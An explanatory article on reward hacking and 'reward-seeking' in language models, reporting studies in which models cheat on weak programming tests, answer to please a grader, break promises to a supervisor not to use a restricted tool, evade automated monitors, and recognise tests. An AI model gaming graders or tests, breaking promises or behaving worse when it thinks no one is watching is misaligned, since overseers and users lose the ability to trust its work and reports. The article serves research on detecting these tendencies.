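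The second kind of misbehaviour was cheating in programming environments with weak tests. On one benchmark with impossible tasks, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat too, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's.

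This is a harsh test on a small model, and we would expect a model to learn behaviour that training rewarded directly. The results are better for behaviour that training did not reward. After learning to cheat at programming, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original model on School of Reward Hacks. After learning to answer harmful mathematics problems, they lied barely more than before, unlike the original model. This fits the OpenAI result, in which the model learned to give bad medical advice but the misbehaviour spread less. In both studies, the earlier training did more to limit the spread of misbehaviour than to prevent the misbehaviour itself.

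It also helps explain why the gains Anthropic found from training on documents about Claude's constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it did not work against the constitution.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for the rules, one said the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from America's interests. The choice of version made little difference. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's view that explaining a rule helps a model apply it, because few people would accept American interests as the main reason for honesty or refusing to help with a weapon. A constitution with more natural reasons might do better.

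The main danger for a tailored reward is an error confined to one format. For example, the tutoring company's reward model might overrate gory detail in history exercises because most of its training labels came from stories. Reinforcement learning would then reward breaking the rule in exercises while enforcing it in stories. The company's model could pass every test that uses stories, just as the original gpt-oss-20b still refused nearly all harmful requests in their plain form.

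### Whose preferences the model follows

The third lesson, giving the grader what it rewards, is the hardest to detect because it produces good behaviour whenever the grader is right. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

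Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this tendency reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model "believes" something here if that information affects its behaviour as if it were true. The grader could be a reward model during training, a scoring program during a test or a monitor after release.

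A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide, since the model may act on such a belief without mentioning it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either. GPT-5.5 treated one such prompt as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training, using these steps:

1. They described a fictional world in which graders prefer one of two programming styles and another authority prefers the other. The authority was either users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law.
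2. A language model expanded each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. These described what each authority preferred, not how AI models behaved.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

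The difference between the two rates is the grader gap:

gap = (rate when the grader prefers the style) − (rate when the other authority prefers it)

For example, suppose the style is a compact way of building lists. If 80% of the first copy's programs use it and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be near zero for a model that followed neither authority and negative for one that followed users.

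The documents need to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences because a model may otherwise infer one authority's preference from the other's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership would support the law, so it adopted the style.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly favoured that authority each time. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

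The main experiment used several stages of an o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the model became more likely to side with the grader during the run, while gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described graders that reward finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed this.

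| Stage of training | Promises broken when graders reward finishing | Promises broken when graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late stage. The late model broke promises at close to the 87% rate even before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the documents in which graders reward honesty. Those documents also described leaders who wanted the task finished, so the late model became honest against its developer's supposed wishes, apparently because honesty would be rewarded. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), describes a test about falsifying regulatory reports in which the same pattern appeared.

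These results concern unfinished models and mainly programming tasks, so they don't establish how the released o3 behaves. The effect also seems to depend on the model or how it was trained. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always produce a measurable increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 may have had less of this training than o3, or a weaker representation of graders, but the result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

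Nobody can yet predict which lesson a model will learn from a given training setup. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Such measurements might eventually explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differed.

### Consequences for a tailored reward

Errors in a reward model can favour reward-seeking as well as teach specific faults. Suppose the tutoring company's reward model scores answers correctly on 95% of prompts. On the other 5%, it scores the answer that the policy calls for 1 point too low, so another answer scores higher. A model that follows the policy and one that gives whichever answer the reward model scores highest would earn the same reward on the 95%, but the second would earn more on the 5%. Its average advantage would be at most 0.05 points, because the other answer deserved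 a lower score than the policy's answer, but it would be consistent. A reward model without errors would remove this advantage, but it wouldn't penalise reward-seeking either.

Adding more training cases may not remove the problem. The company could find prompts on which its model acts on a mistaken belief about the grader, and penalise those answers. But a reward-seeking model could respond by correcting that belief while still seeking reward. It would then pass the new cases, as would a model that follows the policy and had no reason to change.

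Policy-conditioned rewards may make the two lessons even harder to separate. If the trained model sees the written policy in its instructions, the policy is also its best clue to what the reward model will reward. Training on hundreds of policies could teach a model to respect whatever policy it receives, or to use the policy to predict how it will be graded. Both lessons would generalise well to unseen policies, so a developer can't tell from a good result on a benchmark such as CoSApien which one the model has learned.

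The difference matters when something other than the policy changes the model's beliefs about grading. For example, a later model might train on news articles reporting that the company now scores stories by how long children keep reading. The written policy would still ban graphic violence, but a reward-seeking model might start to include it. The model could also relax its standards during a long task if it found no sign of monitoring. Both changes could happen without a new policy or an error by the reward model, and the company's existing tests could miss them because tests usually give the impression that someone is grading.

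A developer can look for this by adapting the contrastive method. The tutoring company would train one copy of its model on documents in which graders reward vivid violence and the company forbids it, and another on documents with the preferences reversed. It would then compare how often the two copies keep the duel offstage. The Apollo and OpenAI study trained each copy on about 20 million tokens of synthetic text, which a small company may find expensive. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt instead costs almost nothing, but a good result from a capable model may only mean that it detected the test.
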